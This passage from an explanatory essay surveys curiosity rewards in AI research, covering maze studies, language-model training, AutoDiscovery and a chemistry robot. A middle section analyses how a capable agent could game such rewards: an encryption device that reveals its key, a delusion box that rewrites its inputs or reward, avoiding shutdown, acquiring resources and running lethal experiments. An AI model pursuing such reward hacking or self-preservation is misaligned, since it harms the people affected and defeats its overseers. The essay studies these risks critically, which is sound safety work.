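In *Merits of Curiosity*, Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2025) used randomly generated mazes to avoid the influence of a game designer. Each standard maze had 100 states, including four rooms of 16 states. The agents estimated where each action led by counting past outcomes, and used those estimates to plan ahead.

Three of the six rewards were novelty, surprise and information gain. A fourth, empowerment, is higher in places where the agent's choice of action makes more difference to what happens next:

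empowerment of a place = largest possible mutual information between the action and the next state

Mutual information is the number of bits you learn about one thing by knowing another. An agent's empowerment is 2 bits if four actions reliably lead to four different places, and 0 if it ends up in a random place whatever it does. The "maximum occupancy principle" combines surprise with a reward for varying one's actions. "Successor-predecessor intrinsic exploration" gives more reward for states that are rarely visited and hard to reach, such as those on the far side of a bottleneck.

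The researchers judged each agent by the share of states it had not yet discovered, the error in its model of where actions lead, and how unevenly it had spread its visits. Spreading visits evenly matters in a changing world because an agent that maps everything once and then stays in a corner will miss later changes. They ran each agent in 50 mazes of each kind for 2,000 steps.

Novelty was consistently best for spreading visits evenly. Surprise and information gain generally did well at discovering states and building an accurate model, because they encouraged the agent to try new actions. But changes to a single room could change the ranking.

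| Type of room | How it differs | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Sink | 50 extra one-way routes lead into it | Novelty discovered states fastest. Agents seeking surprise or information gain kept trying actions that sent them back to the sink. |
| Source | 50 extra one-way routes lead out of it | Surprise and information gain produced better models, because learning the routes took repeated visits that novelty discouraged. |
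| Stochastic | Actions sometimes lead to a random neighbour | Agents seeking surprise or maximum occupancy tended to stay there. |

How well novelty worked also depended on the shape of the maze. It was among the best rewards when the states formed a single line with many routes back to a sink, but among the worst for discovery and model accuracy when they formed a branching tree. A novelty-seeking agent can prefer an action that it knows leads to a rarely visited state over an action it has never tried, so it misses parallel branches. Gruaz and colleagues note that an earlier experiment, which found novelty to be the main drive of human exploration, used an environment much like the line. They recommend repeating it with a tree, since people might appear to have a different motive there.

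They then tried a simple mixture:

reward = α · information gain + (1 − α) · novelty

Across 135 further kinds of maze, the mixture with α at 0.5 did nearly as well on each goal as the best of the six rewards. It also did well at collecting extrinsic rewards, so it is a sensible default for an agent that doesn't know what sort of world it is in. However, the score is relative to the other rewards, not to the best possible exploration, and the mazes are tiny.

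The three goals treat every state as equally worth discovering, modelling or visiting, which is a bigger limitation for science. As with information gain and the grains of dust, someone would have to say which states matter more, and that could change the ranking again.

### Curiosity combined with control

Agents that sought only empowerment did badly in those mazes. They could not predict where an untried action would lead, so unexplored places looked uncontrollable to them and they stayed where they had already been. In *From Curiosity to Competence*, Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025) asked whether empowerment could still help if the agent was also curious. They built a grid with ice, on which the agent slid unpredictably, and lava, which killed it. To leave its starting corner, the agent had to pass through a gap between walls and lava.

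An agent seeking information gain alone discovered the most, but it often died because it kept trying to predict the ice and slid into the lava. An agent seeking only empowerment stayed at the start and never died. An agent rewarded with the sum of the two explored most of the grid and began avoiding uncontrollable places once it recognized them. It discovered more places per death than the agent seeking information gain alone.

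The benefit was smaller for a second agent, Dreamer, which learns its own description of the world from pictures. For Dreamer, Mantiuk and colleagues calculated information gain as the distance between the agent's prediction of the next state and its estimate of that state after seeing the picture. This measure counts what the agent learns about its current state, even if it learns nothing about how the world works, so each reading of instrument B would always be worth 1 bit. Two rewards called "information gain" can therefore behave quite differently, which may partly explain the weaker result.

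Adding empowerment suits a robot that has to survive while it learns, but its value to a scientist is less clear. Much of astronomy concerns things nobody can control, so a strong preference for control would draw an agent away from it.

### Language models

Since 2025, researchers have also used curiosity bonuses when training language models to solve mathematics problems. Usually, a model writes several solutions to each problem, a program checks the final answers, and correct solutions earn a reward. The model may settle too early on a few familiar approaches. In *CDE* (curiosity-driven exploration), Dai, Song and colleagues (2025) added two bonuses to counter this. One depends on how low a probability the model assigned to its solution. The other depends on how much several estimates of the solution's value disagree, much as Plan2Explore rewards disagreement between predictions. They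 report an improvement of about three points over standard training on AIME, an American mathematics competition.

The gain is modest, and it is hard to tell what curiosity would do alone because the main reward still came from a program that checked answers. That check is necessary because nonsense can also be highly improbable. A bonus for unusual solutions makes a model's output more varied, but that doesn't mean the model finds anything out. As with games, someone chose these problems because they have definite answers that a good solver can reach.

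ARC-AGI-3, a set of games without instructions, tests exploration more directly because a player has to discover both the rules and the goal. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reported in March that the best leading AI model scored 0.37%, although people can solve all the games. A revision in April raised the best score to 0.50%. In September, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation reported 62.7% for OpenAI's new model with its standard software. The model scored 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's features for managing what the model keeps in view as it plays.

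The scores rose remarkably within six months, but this can't be counted as a success for curiosity rewards, because we can't tell from a score which rewards a developer used in training. The difference between the two September scores is easier to interpret because both came from the same model. As with Go-Explore, handling past experience better improved the results greatly without any change to what counted as interesting.

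## What a capable agent might do to maximize a curiosity reward

The agents in those tests could only press the buttons of a game or move around a small maze, which limited how strange their best strategy could be. Even so, the Pong agents kept rallies going long enough to make the program malfunction. An AI system that can write software, order equipment and run experiments has many more ways to raise its score.

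### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once a government uses it to control the economy. Goodhart's law extends this to any measure that people turn into a target. For instance, if a university pays researchers for each publication, some will probably split one good paper into five.

Choosing by an imperfect score sometimes works fairly well. Suppose 1,000 research proposals differ in their true worth, and each gets a score equal to its worth plus a random error. If worth and error both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, the most valuable proposal is worth about 3.2 on average, and the highest-scoring one about 2.3. Now suppose that one proposal is a trick that scores 100 but is worth nothing. Someone who compares 20 random proposals has a 2% chance of encountering it, while an agent that searches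 all 1,000 will always choose it.

Arbital's *Unforeseen maximum*, an entry in an online reference work on AI safety, describes this mistake using two functions. Let U be the score that the designer writes down, and V what the designer really values. The designer thinks of several options, sees that the one with the highest U, called π₁, also has a high V, and concludes that a machine should maximize U. But the machine chooses from a larger set of options, which may include some π₀ with

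U(π₀) > U(π₁), and V(π₀) much lower than V(π₁)

The designer therefore has to ask what would get the highest score of everything the machine could do, not just show that good science gets a high one. The *unforeseen maximum* entry suggests that people are bad at answering this because they look for normal, attractive plans and so never think of the strange ones.

Even a simple search can find an unintended way to meet its objective. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) describes an evolutionary algorithm that Bird and Layzell used in 2002 to design an oscillating circuit. The algorithm would have produced an ordinary oscillator in a simulation, but on real hardware it turned the circuit board's tracks into a makeshift radio that amplified signals from nearby machines.

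### Encrypting data and revealing the key

Schmidhuber presented his theory of compression progress at the Singularity Summit in October 2009. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), recounts in *AI Alignment*, MIRI's abridged transcript of a later talk, that he objected during the question period. He said that a machine could get a higher score by building something that encrypts a stream of 1s and 0s and then reveals the key.

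Yudkowsky remembers the talk as proposing the only goal an AI would need. The New Atlantis (2009), a magazine that covered the talk live, describes it mainly as a theory of how human intelligence, art and humour work. The objection matters either way, because Soares quotes a 2007 paper in which Schmidhuber says an agent's goal should be to extend its observations with regularities that are unknown but quickly learnable.

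The trick is easy to work through with made-up numbers:

1. The device writes a million 1s, which a compressor could describe in about 20 bits.
2. It encrypts them with a secret key of 256 random bits. Without the key, the result looks like noise.
3. The agent records the result. Its compressor finds no pattern, so its history grows by a million bits.
4. The device reveals the key. If the agent already knows the encryption method, it can now replace the million bits with the key and a short instruction, fewer than 300 bits in all.

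The agent earns nearly 1,000,000 bits of compression progress. In the earlier example, Newton's law saved 6,800 bits over 1,000 falls, so one cycle of the device earns as much as almost 150 such discoveries. The device then chooses a new key and starts again. The reward never runs out, because each new key makes the next million bits look random.

An ideal compressor with unlimited computing time would find the short description before the device revealed the key, so the trick would earn no reward. But such a compressor could never get better at compressing any data, so the agent would earn no reward for doing science either. Compression progress requires a limited compressor, and the same limit makes the trick possible.

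A reward for learning progress has a similar weakness. If the device keeps sending bits under a key it has revealed, the agent's expected surprisal falls from 1 bit per reading to almost zero, compared with a total fall of only 0.531 for Instrument C. To earn this reward again, the agent needs a new key and something that makes its program treat the new stream as a separate activity, such as a numbered dial on the device. For novelty and prediction error rewards, a source of random bits is enough.

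Information gain is much less vulnerable to this device, so it passes Yudkowsky's particular test, but it still fails the general one. If every key is equally likely, the agent's uncertainty about the key is 256 bits, so it can learn at most 256 bits about the key per cycle, however long the message is. That limit assumes the agent updates its beliefs correctly. An agent with the wrong hypotheses can keep collecting information gain forever, as happened when instrument C alternated. Even an agent that reasons perfectly can get a high score more easily by photographing a million randomly placed grains of dust, which would give it a million bits.

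A designer might try to rule out the trick by refusing to count data that the agent produced itself, but this would exclude most of chemistry, because chemists produce nearly all their data. Banning encryption would still allow similar tricks, such as building a device that prints the output of a complicated formula and later prints the formula. When a designer forbids the best-scoring plan, the next best is often very similar, a pattern MIRI calls the "nearest unblocked strategy." A more promising rule would count only savings that also help with other data. It would exclude the key to a single message but count the law of gravity, which helps with data on every falling object. But somebody would have to choose the other data, just as somebody had to choose the list of predictions for information gain.

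A different reply draws on Schmidhuber's argument that any system with future goals should compress its history, because short explanations of the past help it plan. An agent that compressed only for this reason would have no use for the device, since the keys don't help it plan. But the regularities worth finding would then depend on the agent's other goals, so compression would no longer be an independent objective.

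In the emailed interview *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, Schmidhuber wrote that attempts to ensure that all AIs are provably friendly "seem doomed", because once someone publishes a recipe for self-improving AI, users will give their systems many different goals. That forecast may be realistic, but it doesn't address what a machine would do if its goal were compression progress.

### Rewriting the inputs

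Instead of building an encryption device in the world, an agent might find it easier to change what its own sensors report. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) study this possibility with an imaginary device called the delusion box. The box sits between the world and the agent, and at each step the agent can send it a program that rewrites the next observation. At first the box passes everything through unchanged. Ring and Orseau ask which of four idealized agents, all with unlimited computing power, would use it.

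The reinforcement-learning agent receives its reward as part of its observation, so it can program the box to report the maximum reward of 1 at every step. Let P be the probability it gives to the box being real, and r the average reward it expects if the box is real but it leaves it alone. Using the box is worth at least P. Leaving it alone is worth at most P · r + (1 − P), even if the agent would get a perfect reward in a world without a box. It will therefore use the box once

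P > 1 / (2 − r)

An agent that expects an average reward of 0.5 will do so when it is more than two thirds sure that the box exists.

The goal-seeking agent gets utility when its observations indicate that it has reached a goal, and each step of delay halves the value. Suppose the goal takes 20 steps of real work, but 3 false observations from the box would look like success. The agent will use the box even if it thinks the chance that the box exists is only about one in 130,000. The prediction-seeking agent, which gets a point for each observation it predicts correctly, programs the box to show it something simple. This is the opposite of curiosity, because real observations can only cause the agent to make mistakes.

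The knowledge-seeking agent seeks observations that rule out as many possible environments as it can. If it uses the box to replace its observations with the output of its own program, it learns nothing more about the world behind the box. Ring and Orseau conclude that this agent "will not consistently use" the box, which leaves room for occasional use. Their claim is about an ideal agent that already knows its environment, but they expect a learning agent to come to behave the same way. They describe most of their results as statements and arguments, with proofs only where possible.

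Their knowledge-seeker also maximizes the entropy of its observations. This makes no difference in the paper because its environments are deterministic programs. In a random environment, the agent could connect the box to instrument B and watch random bits, much as the entropy-seeking agents in Aslanides' maze watched the noise source. An agent that maximized Lindley's expected information gain would have no reason to do this.

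Most of the curious programs in the earlier sections would lack this resistance. A robot trained with VIME, for example, receives its information gain as a number, and its learning program adjusts its behaviour to increase it. If the robot could overwrite the number, it would be in the same position as the reinforcement-learning agent, whatever the number was meant to measure.

### An objective that does not count harm

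Ring and Orseau suggest that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for an artificial general intelligence, because it stays interested in the real world. But an agent can seek real knowledge by dangerous means. Suppose researchers think a dose of a new compound is equally likely to be lethal or harmless to people. Giving the dose to a person would settle the question and yield 1 bit of information. A test on cultured cells that gives the right answer 80% of the time would yield about 0.28 bits. An agent that maximizes information gain per experiment would choose to test the dose on a person, because the formula contains no term for the death.

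Soares quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell on the general problem. If an objective depends on only some of the variables that matter, a system that optimizes it will often push the others to extreme values. A designer could subtract a penalty:

value of an experiment = expected information gain − λ · expected harm

Information theory defines the first term, but someone has to define harm and choose λ, the number of bits that would justify one unit of harm. A capable agent would also look for harms that the definition doesn't cover.

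Some of the harm could come from the agent's preparations. MIRI's transcript argues that very different goals lead to similar intermediate steps, such as acquiring resources, gaining computing power and avoiding being shut off. These steps would also help a knowledge-seeking agent, which could learn more with a larger telescope and would learn nothing after someone switched it off. Ring and Orseau find that when the environment can alter the agent's code, their knowledge-seeker tries to prevent this so that it can keep choosing its actions intelligently.

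### Trying everything

Exploration can be dangerous even for an agent that explores only in order to do its job well. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, consider agents that pursue an external reward and are guaranteed, in every environment a computer could simulate, to satisfy

best achievable value − agent's value → 0

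as time goes on. The best achievable value is what the best possible behaviour could earn from the agent's present position. An agent that has fallen into a trap therefore counts as optimal if nothing better is possible from inside the trap.

The guarantee forces the agent to try everything over and over. Suppose the agent has jumped off a wall ten times and decided never to do it again. There is a possible world that matches everything it has seen, but in which the eleventh jump brings the maximum reward forever. The agent would fall short in that world, which would break the guarantee. The same reasoning applies to the hundredth jump and to every other sequence of actions a computer could specify.

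Now suppose that some course of action gives at least a probability ε of destroying the agent each time. The chance of surviving n attempts is at most

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If each attempt has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 500 attempts is less than 1%. Cohen and colleagues conclude that the agent will almost certainly either be destroyed or lose the ability to destroy itself, which they call being incapacitated. They compare this to a mental hospital, where the staff know that even a pen gives a patient this ability. The proof assumes that the real world offers no way to get nearly perfect rewards forever. It also applies to any event, not only the agent's destruction. For example, a laboratory leak that kills people will either happen or become impossible for the agent to cause.

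The theorem gives no timescale for this, and nobody has to build an agent with so strong a guarantee. Cohen and colleagues give an example of a Bayesian agent that stops exploring. One action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0, but may switch permanently to 1 at some unknown time. The agent begins with even odds that the switch will never happen. If it tries the second action at step 100 and gets 0, the probability it assigns to the switch ever happening falls to 1 in 103, and it does better by not trying again. It may miss a large reward, but the researchers consider such caution reasonable.

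The theorem also doesn't cover agents with no goal except curiosity. A curious agent that plans ahead has a reason to stay alive, since it can't learn anything once it is destroyed, but it can avoid only the dangers it recognizes. In the ice-and-lava grid of Mantiuk and colleagues, the agent seeking information gain often died while trying to predict the ice. A curious agent also has no comparable reason to spare something else once it has learned all it can from that thing.

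Cohen and colleagues propose an agent, Mentee, that explores by handing control to a mentor, such as a human expert. The probability that it does so rises with the information it expects to gain. Otherwise, it does whatever it currently believes will bring the most reward. They prove that in the long run it does at least as well as the mentor and relies on the mentor less and less. However, the safety of the exploration depends on the mentor. A scientific version would learn from experiments that a careful scientist was willing to try, and might miss discoveries that required stranger experiments.

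### Would a curious AI protect people?

Some people expect curiosity to make AI safe. When Elon Musk launched his company xAI in July 2023, he argued that an AI trying to understand the universe would favour humanity, because a universe with people is more interesting than one without them. Schmidhuber has argued in interviews that curious AIs will be fascinated by life and by their origins in human civilization, at least until they fully understand them.

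This makes some sense, because extinction can't be undone, and an agent that looks far enough ahead should hesitate to destroy something it hasn't finished studying. Biologists make a similar case for protecting rainforests full of species that nobody has described. People are also unusually rich subjects to study, since they keep producing new languages, machines and mathematics that would be hard to predict from past records.

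But the argument contains the mistake described in the *unforeseen maximum* entry. It shows that people would score well, not that they are the highest-scoring use of the same matter and energy. If the reward is compression progress, the encryption device earns nearly a million bits per cycle and needs only electricity. If the reward is information gain, dust would suffice in place of people. Relying on curiosity to protect people requires a reward on which people outscore all such alternatives, and none of the rewards so far has that property.

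Being interesting is also poor protection. Scientists find mice interesting, and they keep them in cages, give them diseases and dissect them. An agent might learn more about human beings by infecting a city than by leaving it alone. Soares describes human values as fragile, meaning that a future with almost everything people value could still lose most of its worth if it lacked one thing, such as freedom. A future in which people are kept alive as specimens would be an example. Even that protection might not last, because an agent rewarded for learning loses interest in a subject as it comes to understand it. Schmidhuber concedes this with the qualification "until they fully understand them".

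Musk could answer that he meant a richer kind of curiosity than these formulas describe, closer to that of a humane scientist. That would be more reassuring, but a humane scientist declines to run certain experiments because she cares about the people in them, so the objective would have to include that concern too. Yudkowsky (2011) argues in *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* that simple designs will not be enough, and that an AI should learn and inherit detailed human values.

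### Explaining without acting

Another approach is to build a system that seeks explanations but doesn't act. Yoshua Bengio, Michael Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose one, which they call Scientist AI, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. One part would form theories to explain its data, and another would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. The system would have no goals of its own in the world, so it would have no reason to build encryption devices, acquire a larger telescope or resist being switched off.

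A curious agent can raise its score by changing which data it receives. Scientist AI could not, because it would be scored on how well its theories account for data that somebody else has supplied. People could still ask it which experiment would be most informative and, separately, how likely each one was to injure someone. In the case of the new compound, they would learn that a test on a person offers 1 bit of information and might kill that person, and they would choose to test it on the cells instead.

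One drawback of this approach is that people would have to approve or carry out each experiment, which could be much slower than letting an agent run a laboratory, and competitors might not accept the delay. A user could also turn the system back into an agent by repeatedly asking which action would best achieve some goal and connecting the answers to a robot. And people would still need to choose questions. A score for scientific interest could help them choose, and its errors would probably do less damage there than in an agent that acts on them, because a scientist who found an encryption device at the top of her list of experiments could cross it out.

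## Choosing real hypotheses and experiments by a curiosity reward

A laboratory can run perhaps a thousand experiments, far fewer than the billions of frames on which a game-playing agent can practise. In *A curious formulation robot enables the discovery of a novel protocell behavior*, Grizou, Points and colleagues (2020) tested whether a curiosity method could make better use of that many experiments than choosing them at random.

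### A robot that sets itself targets

Their robot mixed four oils, placed droplets of the mixture in a dish of watery solution and filmed them for 90 seconds. Such droplets can swim, divide and merge, and chemists study them as crude models of early cells. The robot varied the proportions of the oils and measured how fast the droplets moved and how much they divided. For each experiment it went through four steps:

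1. Pick a target at random, meaning a combination of speed and division, with all combinations equally likely.
2. Fit a model to all the results so far, to predict what each mixture will do.
3. Make the mixture that should come closest to the target.
4. Record what happens, whether or not it hits the target.

The robot explored by choosing target outcomes at random instead of choosing recipes at random. It computed no reward for novelty, surprise or learning. Grizou and colleagues compare the robot to a beginner at golf. Someone who tenses muscles at random will mostly miss the ball, while someone who aims at random spots will learn to send it to many places, even if some of the spots are out of reach.

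Aiming at outcomes helps most when nearly all recipes give the same dull result. At 27°C, only about 29 of 1,000 random mixtures produced droplets faster than 3 millimetres a second, compared with 395 of the 1,000 that the robot chose. The robot's experiments covered 73% of the range of behaviour the researchers had marked out, compared with 22% for random mixing. The robot's first 128 experiments produced as much variety as 1,000 random ones. These are averages of three runs, and random mixing is an easy method to beat. In the paper's abstract, the researchers claim ten times more variety, which fits the count of fast droplets better than the coverage, where the ratio was 3.3.

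The researchers discovered the effect of temperature by accident. In the third run, no droplet moved faster than 5 millimetres a second, although the method and the oils hadn't changed. The researchers checked the chemicals, the robot and the tracking software, and came to suspect the room temperature, which nobody had recorded. They then ran both methods at controlled temperatures of 22.6°C and 27°C. Under the robot's method, the number of fast droplets rose from 93 at the lower temperature to 395 at the higher one. With random mixing it rose from 19 to 29, a difference that could easily be chance. In longer experiments on one recipe, the droplets sped up twice and passed through six stages of motion, whose timing varied with temperature.

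The robot's data clearly made the temperature effect easier to see, but Grizou and colleagues go too far in concluding that only the curiosity algorithm made the observation possible. A chemist with a thermometer might have found the effect some other way. The robot could not have found it by itself because it could neither vary nor measure temperature, so a cold day only made its model's predictions worse. The chemists noticed the effect because they expected repeated runs to agree.

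They had also chosen what counted as an outcome. If they had included the direction in which each droplet first drifts, which is probably mostly random, the robot would have used some of its experiments trying to produce results it couldn't control. *Robotic Modules for the Programmable Chemputation of Molecules and Materials*, a later account of the laboratory's machines, reports that the droplet robots led to many other automated systems in the group. This shows the hardware was useful, but it is weak evidence for the curiosity algorithm.

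### Rewarding a language model's change of mind

The droplet robot picked recipes. AutoDiscovery, a program that Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025), in *AUTODISCOVERY*, describe, picks hypotheses. A user gives it a dataset and a description of the columns, but no research question. It then repeats the following steps:

1. The program shows a language model the description of the data and the earlier findings along one line of inquiry. The model proposes an analysis and a hypothesis about how it will turn out.
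2. The program asks the model 30 times whether the hypothesis is true, without showing it any results.
3. Further calls to the model write code for the analysis, fix errors and summarize what the code found.
4. The program shows the model these results and asks another 30 times.
5. If the average belief has crossed one half, the program records a surprise and a reward of 1. Otherwise the reward is 0.
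6. The hypothesis joins a tree, below the finding it grew out of, and the rewards determine which branch the program extends next.

The program turns answers into beliefs by counting. If k₁ of the n answers before the analysis are "true", and k₂ of the n answers after it, then

average belief before = (1 + k₁) / (2 + n)

average belief after = (1 + k₁ + k₂) / (2 + 2n)

where the extra 1 and 2 stand for a starting point with no opinion. Suppose the model says "true" 27 times out of 30 beforehand and never afterwards. The average belief falls from 88% to 45%, which counts as a surprise. If it says "true" all 30 times beforehand and once afterwards, the average ends at 52%, and the program records no surprise although the model has almost completely reversed its answer.

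Agarwal and colleagues also calculate information gain, the divergence between the model's beliefs before and after the analysis, but their original search rewarded only whether the belief crossed a threshold. A drop from 16 "true" answers to 14 therefore received the same reward as a drop from 29 to 0. A model that had no opinion before or after the analysis and answered at random would produce a surprise on about 35% of hypotheses. In February 2026 the team replaced this reward with one that grows with the size of the shift.

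To choose a branch, the program uses Monte Carlo tree search, a technique familiar from programs that play Go. Each branch gets a score:

score = share of surprises in the branch + C · √(2 · ln M / N)

where N is the number of visits to the branch, M the number of visits to the point it grew from, and C a constant. The second term works much like a count bonus, because it is larger for neglected branches. The first sends the program back to wherever it has found surprises before. Like the robot dog that returned to activities in which it was making progress, the search relies on good findings lying near earlier ones.

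Agarwal and colleagues tested AutoDiscovery on 21 datasets from biology, economics, finance and the behavioural sciences, with 500 hypotheses for each. They compared it with four other ways of searching for the same reward, all using OpenAI's GPT-4o:

- proposing each hypothesis without knowledge of the others
- following a single line in which each hypothesis builds on the last
- always extending the branch with the best record
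- keeping only the eight best hypotheses at each level of the tree.

AutoDiscovery found 5% to 29% more surprises than these methods and did best on 17 of the 21 datasets. With o4-mini, a model trained to reason at length, it did no better than always extending the best branch. These tests measure how efficiently the program collects its reward, but not whether the reward is worth collecting. The team asked people about that.

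### Surprising to people, but no more interesting

The team pooled 1,620 hypotheses that searches with four different rewards had produced from four datasets. Three people with a master's degree or doctorate in science, engineering or a similar subject judged each hypothesis. The table gives the share of each reward's hypotheses that surprised people, and the hypotheses' average ratings for interest and usefulness on a scale from 0 to 1.

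| Reward used in the search | Surprised people | Interest | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift in the model's belief | 67% | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Model says the hypothesis is surprising | 11% | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Model says it is interesting | 15% | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Model says it is useful | 21% | 0.73 | 0.78 |

Measuring how far a model's answers move evidently works much better than asking the model whether it is surprised. But the survey asked people how strongly they believed each hypothesis, not whether they were surprised, and the researchers presumably compared these beliefs with the results. If so, the 67% mostly shows that people and the model rated the same claims plausible before seeing the data. Participants typically spent about a minute on each hypothesis, and many knew little about the field, although the figure was similar, at 62%, for those who knew it well.

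The other two columns, interest and usefulness, matter more for someone trying to write scientific interest as an objective. People rated findings the search selected for surprise as no more interesting than findings it selected in other ways. Agarwal and colleagues take this as a sign that interest and usefulness are too subjective to measure well, and the ratings are indeed nearly uniform. But we would also expect this result if surprise and interest were different things, and the study doesn't show which explanation is right.

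### When earlier findings count

The 2025 program asked for each prior belief without considering earlier findings, so a finding could count as a surprise even if earlier ones had made it obvious. For example, if the program unexpectedly found that richer people in a survey save less, it could earn further rewards by finding the same among men, women and people over forty.

Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues (2026) tried to correct this in *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery*. They first asked experts in neuroscience and social science to judge each hypothesis alongside the five most similar earlier findings. The experts thought earlier findings already gave much of the answer for about 30% of the neuroscience hypotheses and 25% of the social science hypotheses that AutoDiscovery had counted as surprising. The samples were small (44 and 32 hypotheses), and the appendix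 that should describe the study is still a placeholder.

Before asking for the prior belief, the correction retrieves the 25 earlier hypotheses most similar to the new one and adds them and their results to the prompt. A hypothesis now counts as a surprise if the average belief after the analysis differs from this informed prior by at least 0.3. On five datasets, with 200 hypotheses per run, the number of surprises fell from about 85 to 53. The paper calls this 37.5% of surprises spurious, but the figure is net, because the informed priors removed 53.5% of the original surprises and created new ones equal to 16% of the original number.

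Agarwal and colleagues attribute the new surprises to misleading earlier evidence. Some of these surprises may be the most valuable results, because scientists also take notice when a result breaks a pattern they thought they had established.

Paying the search for informed surprises instead of the original ones made no difference to how many it found. The team therefore changed which hypotheses the program considers:

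- It removes candidates that repeat earlier hypotheses.
- It drops a candidate if the retrieved findings shift the model's prior by more than 0.2, since they probably already imply the answer.
- Among the rest, it picks the candidate least similar to what it has already tested.

With 500 hypotheses per run, the revised search accumulated 30.62% more informed surprises than the original, or about 41 more. Compared with a version of the original search that removed repeats as it ran, the gain was 13.37%, so roughly half of the improvement came from not testing the same hypothesis twice. The revised search did about as well when the team put the old reward back, so the gain came from how the program chose its candidates, not from the new reward. The third change amounts to novelty search.

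The comparison is somewhat circular, because the search uses the same model's beliefs to filter candidates and later to define surprise. An informed surprise also depends on the order of discovery. If the program has already confirmed a pattern in ten special cases, the general law behind them will hardly change the model's belief and will get no reward. A reward for compression progress would reward finding the law, since it replaces ten statements with one.

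### What a stated belief measures

All these results use the frequency of a model's answers as a measure of its degree of belief. In a test of this measure described in the February 2026 revision of the 2025 paper, GPT-4o gave the statement "Health is a strong predictor of lifespan" an average belief of 96%. When the researchers put 25 supporting and 25 contradicting facts in the prompt, the figure fell to 51%. Evenly balanced evidence should have left a well-founded belief roughly where it was, but the model answered as though it had no previous opinion.

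For this reason AutoDiscovery does the updating itself. It pools the answers from before and after, which gave 74% in this case. Because the program asks the same number of times before and after, the new evidence gets the same weight as the old belief, whether the data cover 80 people or 80,000. The revision lets a researcher change this weight, so the size of a surprise depends partly on the researcher's choice. Asking 300 times instead of 30 would also make the calculated information gain much larger, without anyone learning more about the world.

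The test also raises a doubt about the 2026 correction, because informed priors depend on a model weighing retrieved findings against what it learned in training. If the newer model, GPT-5-mini, also gives too much weight to its prompt, some of the surprises the correction removed were real. The experts' figures of 25% and 30% are at least fairly close to the 37.5%.

Yes-or-no answers can also make a model's belief look stronger than it is, because a model that leans moderately toward "true" may say "true" nearly every time. The team now offers five answers, from "definitely false" to "definitely true", and lets the model decline to comment, which separates ignorance from evenly balanced evidence. Changing the answer options cannot show whether a model predicts a result from knowledge of the subject or because the paper that first reported it was in its training data. Several of the datasets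 come from published studies, so the model may have been trained on them. Agarwal and colleagues write that surprising the model is "only a proxy for novelty to humans".

### False results that pay well

A reward for surprise favours mistakes, because a wrong answer is more likely than a right one to contradict what a well-informed model expects. Suppose AutoDiscovery tests 500 hypotheses, the model's expectation is correct for 90% of them, and 2% of the analyses contain an error that reverses the result. The 490 sound analyses produce 49 genuine surprises, and the 10 faulty ones produce 9 false surprises, so errors in 2% of the analyses account for about 16% of the surprises. If a better model's expectations were correct 99% of the time, there would be about 5 genuine surprises and 10 false ones. As a model's knowledge improves, a larger share of its surprises will be errors unless the analyses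 improve too.

The tree search can make this worse. If someone has coded smokers as 0 and non-smokers as 1 in a file whose description has the codes reversed, many hypotheses about smoking will give surprising results, and the program will keep returning to that branch.

Agarwal and colleagues checked for mistakes by having annotators from their team examine 175 analyses of one dataset. The annotators judged about 98% of the plans valid and about 98% of the programs faithful to them. This is reassuring about ordinary errors, but checking only the rewarded findings would be more informative, since mistakes should be more common among them. The team also reports that the model occasionally invents variables not in the data, and that instructions do not completely prevent this.

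An analysis can also mislead without containing any error. One printed example uses records from 80 brain donors to test whether education changes the link between Alzheimer's damage and a person's last score on a test of mental ability. It found no sign of an effect, but a sample of 80 could easily miss a modest one. If the model had judged the hypothesis true before the test and false afterward, the program would have received a reward for running a weak test. Surprises in the main experiments did tend to be shifts from true to false. The model judges only whether this dataset supports the hypothesis, so "false" can be the correct answer even if education does change the link in people generally.

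The program can just as easily make the opposite mistake and accept false hypotheses. If none of 500 hypotheses were true and the program accepted any that passed the usual 5% threshold, it would accept about 25 by chance. A scientist could guard against both mistakes by retesting surprising results on data that the search has not used, if such data exist.

### Five requirements for curiosity

Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues argue in the position paper *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) that most agents built on language models do not explore out of curiosity. Schmidhuber is a co-author, and the paper's definition of curiosity comes largely from the tradition he started. A language model is a fixed function that turns a text into probabilities for the next piece of text. Common methods for making it explore either draw more varied samples from those probabilities or change the text in the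 prompt, and neither changes the function. An agent that proposes ten ideas at random and tests them in any order varies its output but does not predict which test would teach it the most.

Amayuelas and colleagues set out five requirements for a curious agent and offer behavioural tests for four of them. The tests are intended for systems whose inner workings nobody can inspect.

| The agent must | Test |
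|---|---|
| Predict how its environment will respond to its actions | Ask for a prediction before each action and score it against the outcome. |
| Improve the predictions through interaction | After a set of observations, its errors on new cases fall by more than those of an agent that did not receive them. |
| Act in order to learn | Among actions equally useful for the task, it prefers the more informative one, and the preference disappears when researchers turn off its curiosity signal. |
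| Retain what it learns | Its accuracy survives clearing the prompt if it keeps its stored memory, but not if researchers erase the memory as well. |
| Choose what to investigate | None |

The fifth requirement applies only to an agent that works without a given problem. Researchers could apply the third test to the three instruments by offering an agent one more reading from B or C at the same price. A curious agent should choose C until it knows the setting. An ordinary language model has no separate curiosity signal to turn off, so researchers could run only half of this test on it.

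The curiosity bonus that Dai and colleagues used in mathematics training fails the first requirement because it measures how unusual the model's own output is. Programs that store notes on past failures may learn from experience, but they don't choose actions based on what they predict they will learn. Amayuelas and colleagues are more favourable about AutoDiscovery, whose next step depends on where it predicts surprises. But the original version would probably fail their second test, because it collected every prior belief without showing the model any earlier findings, so its predictions could not improve. The 2026 version comes much closer to passing because retrieved findings moved the model's predictions toward the eventual result more often than away from it.

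### Learning within the prompt

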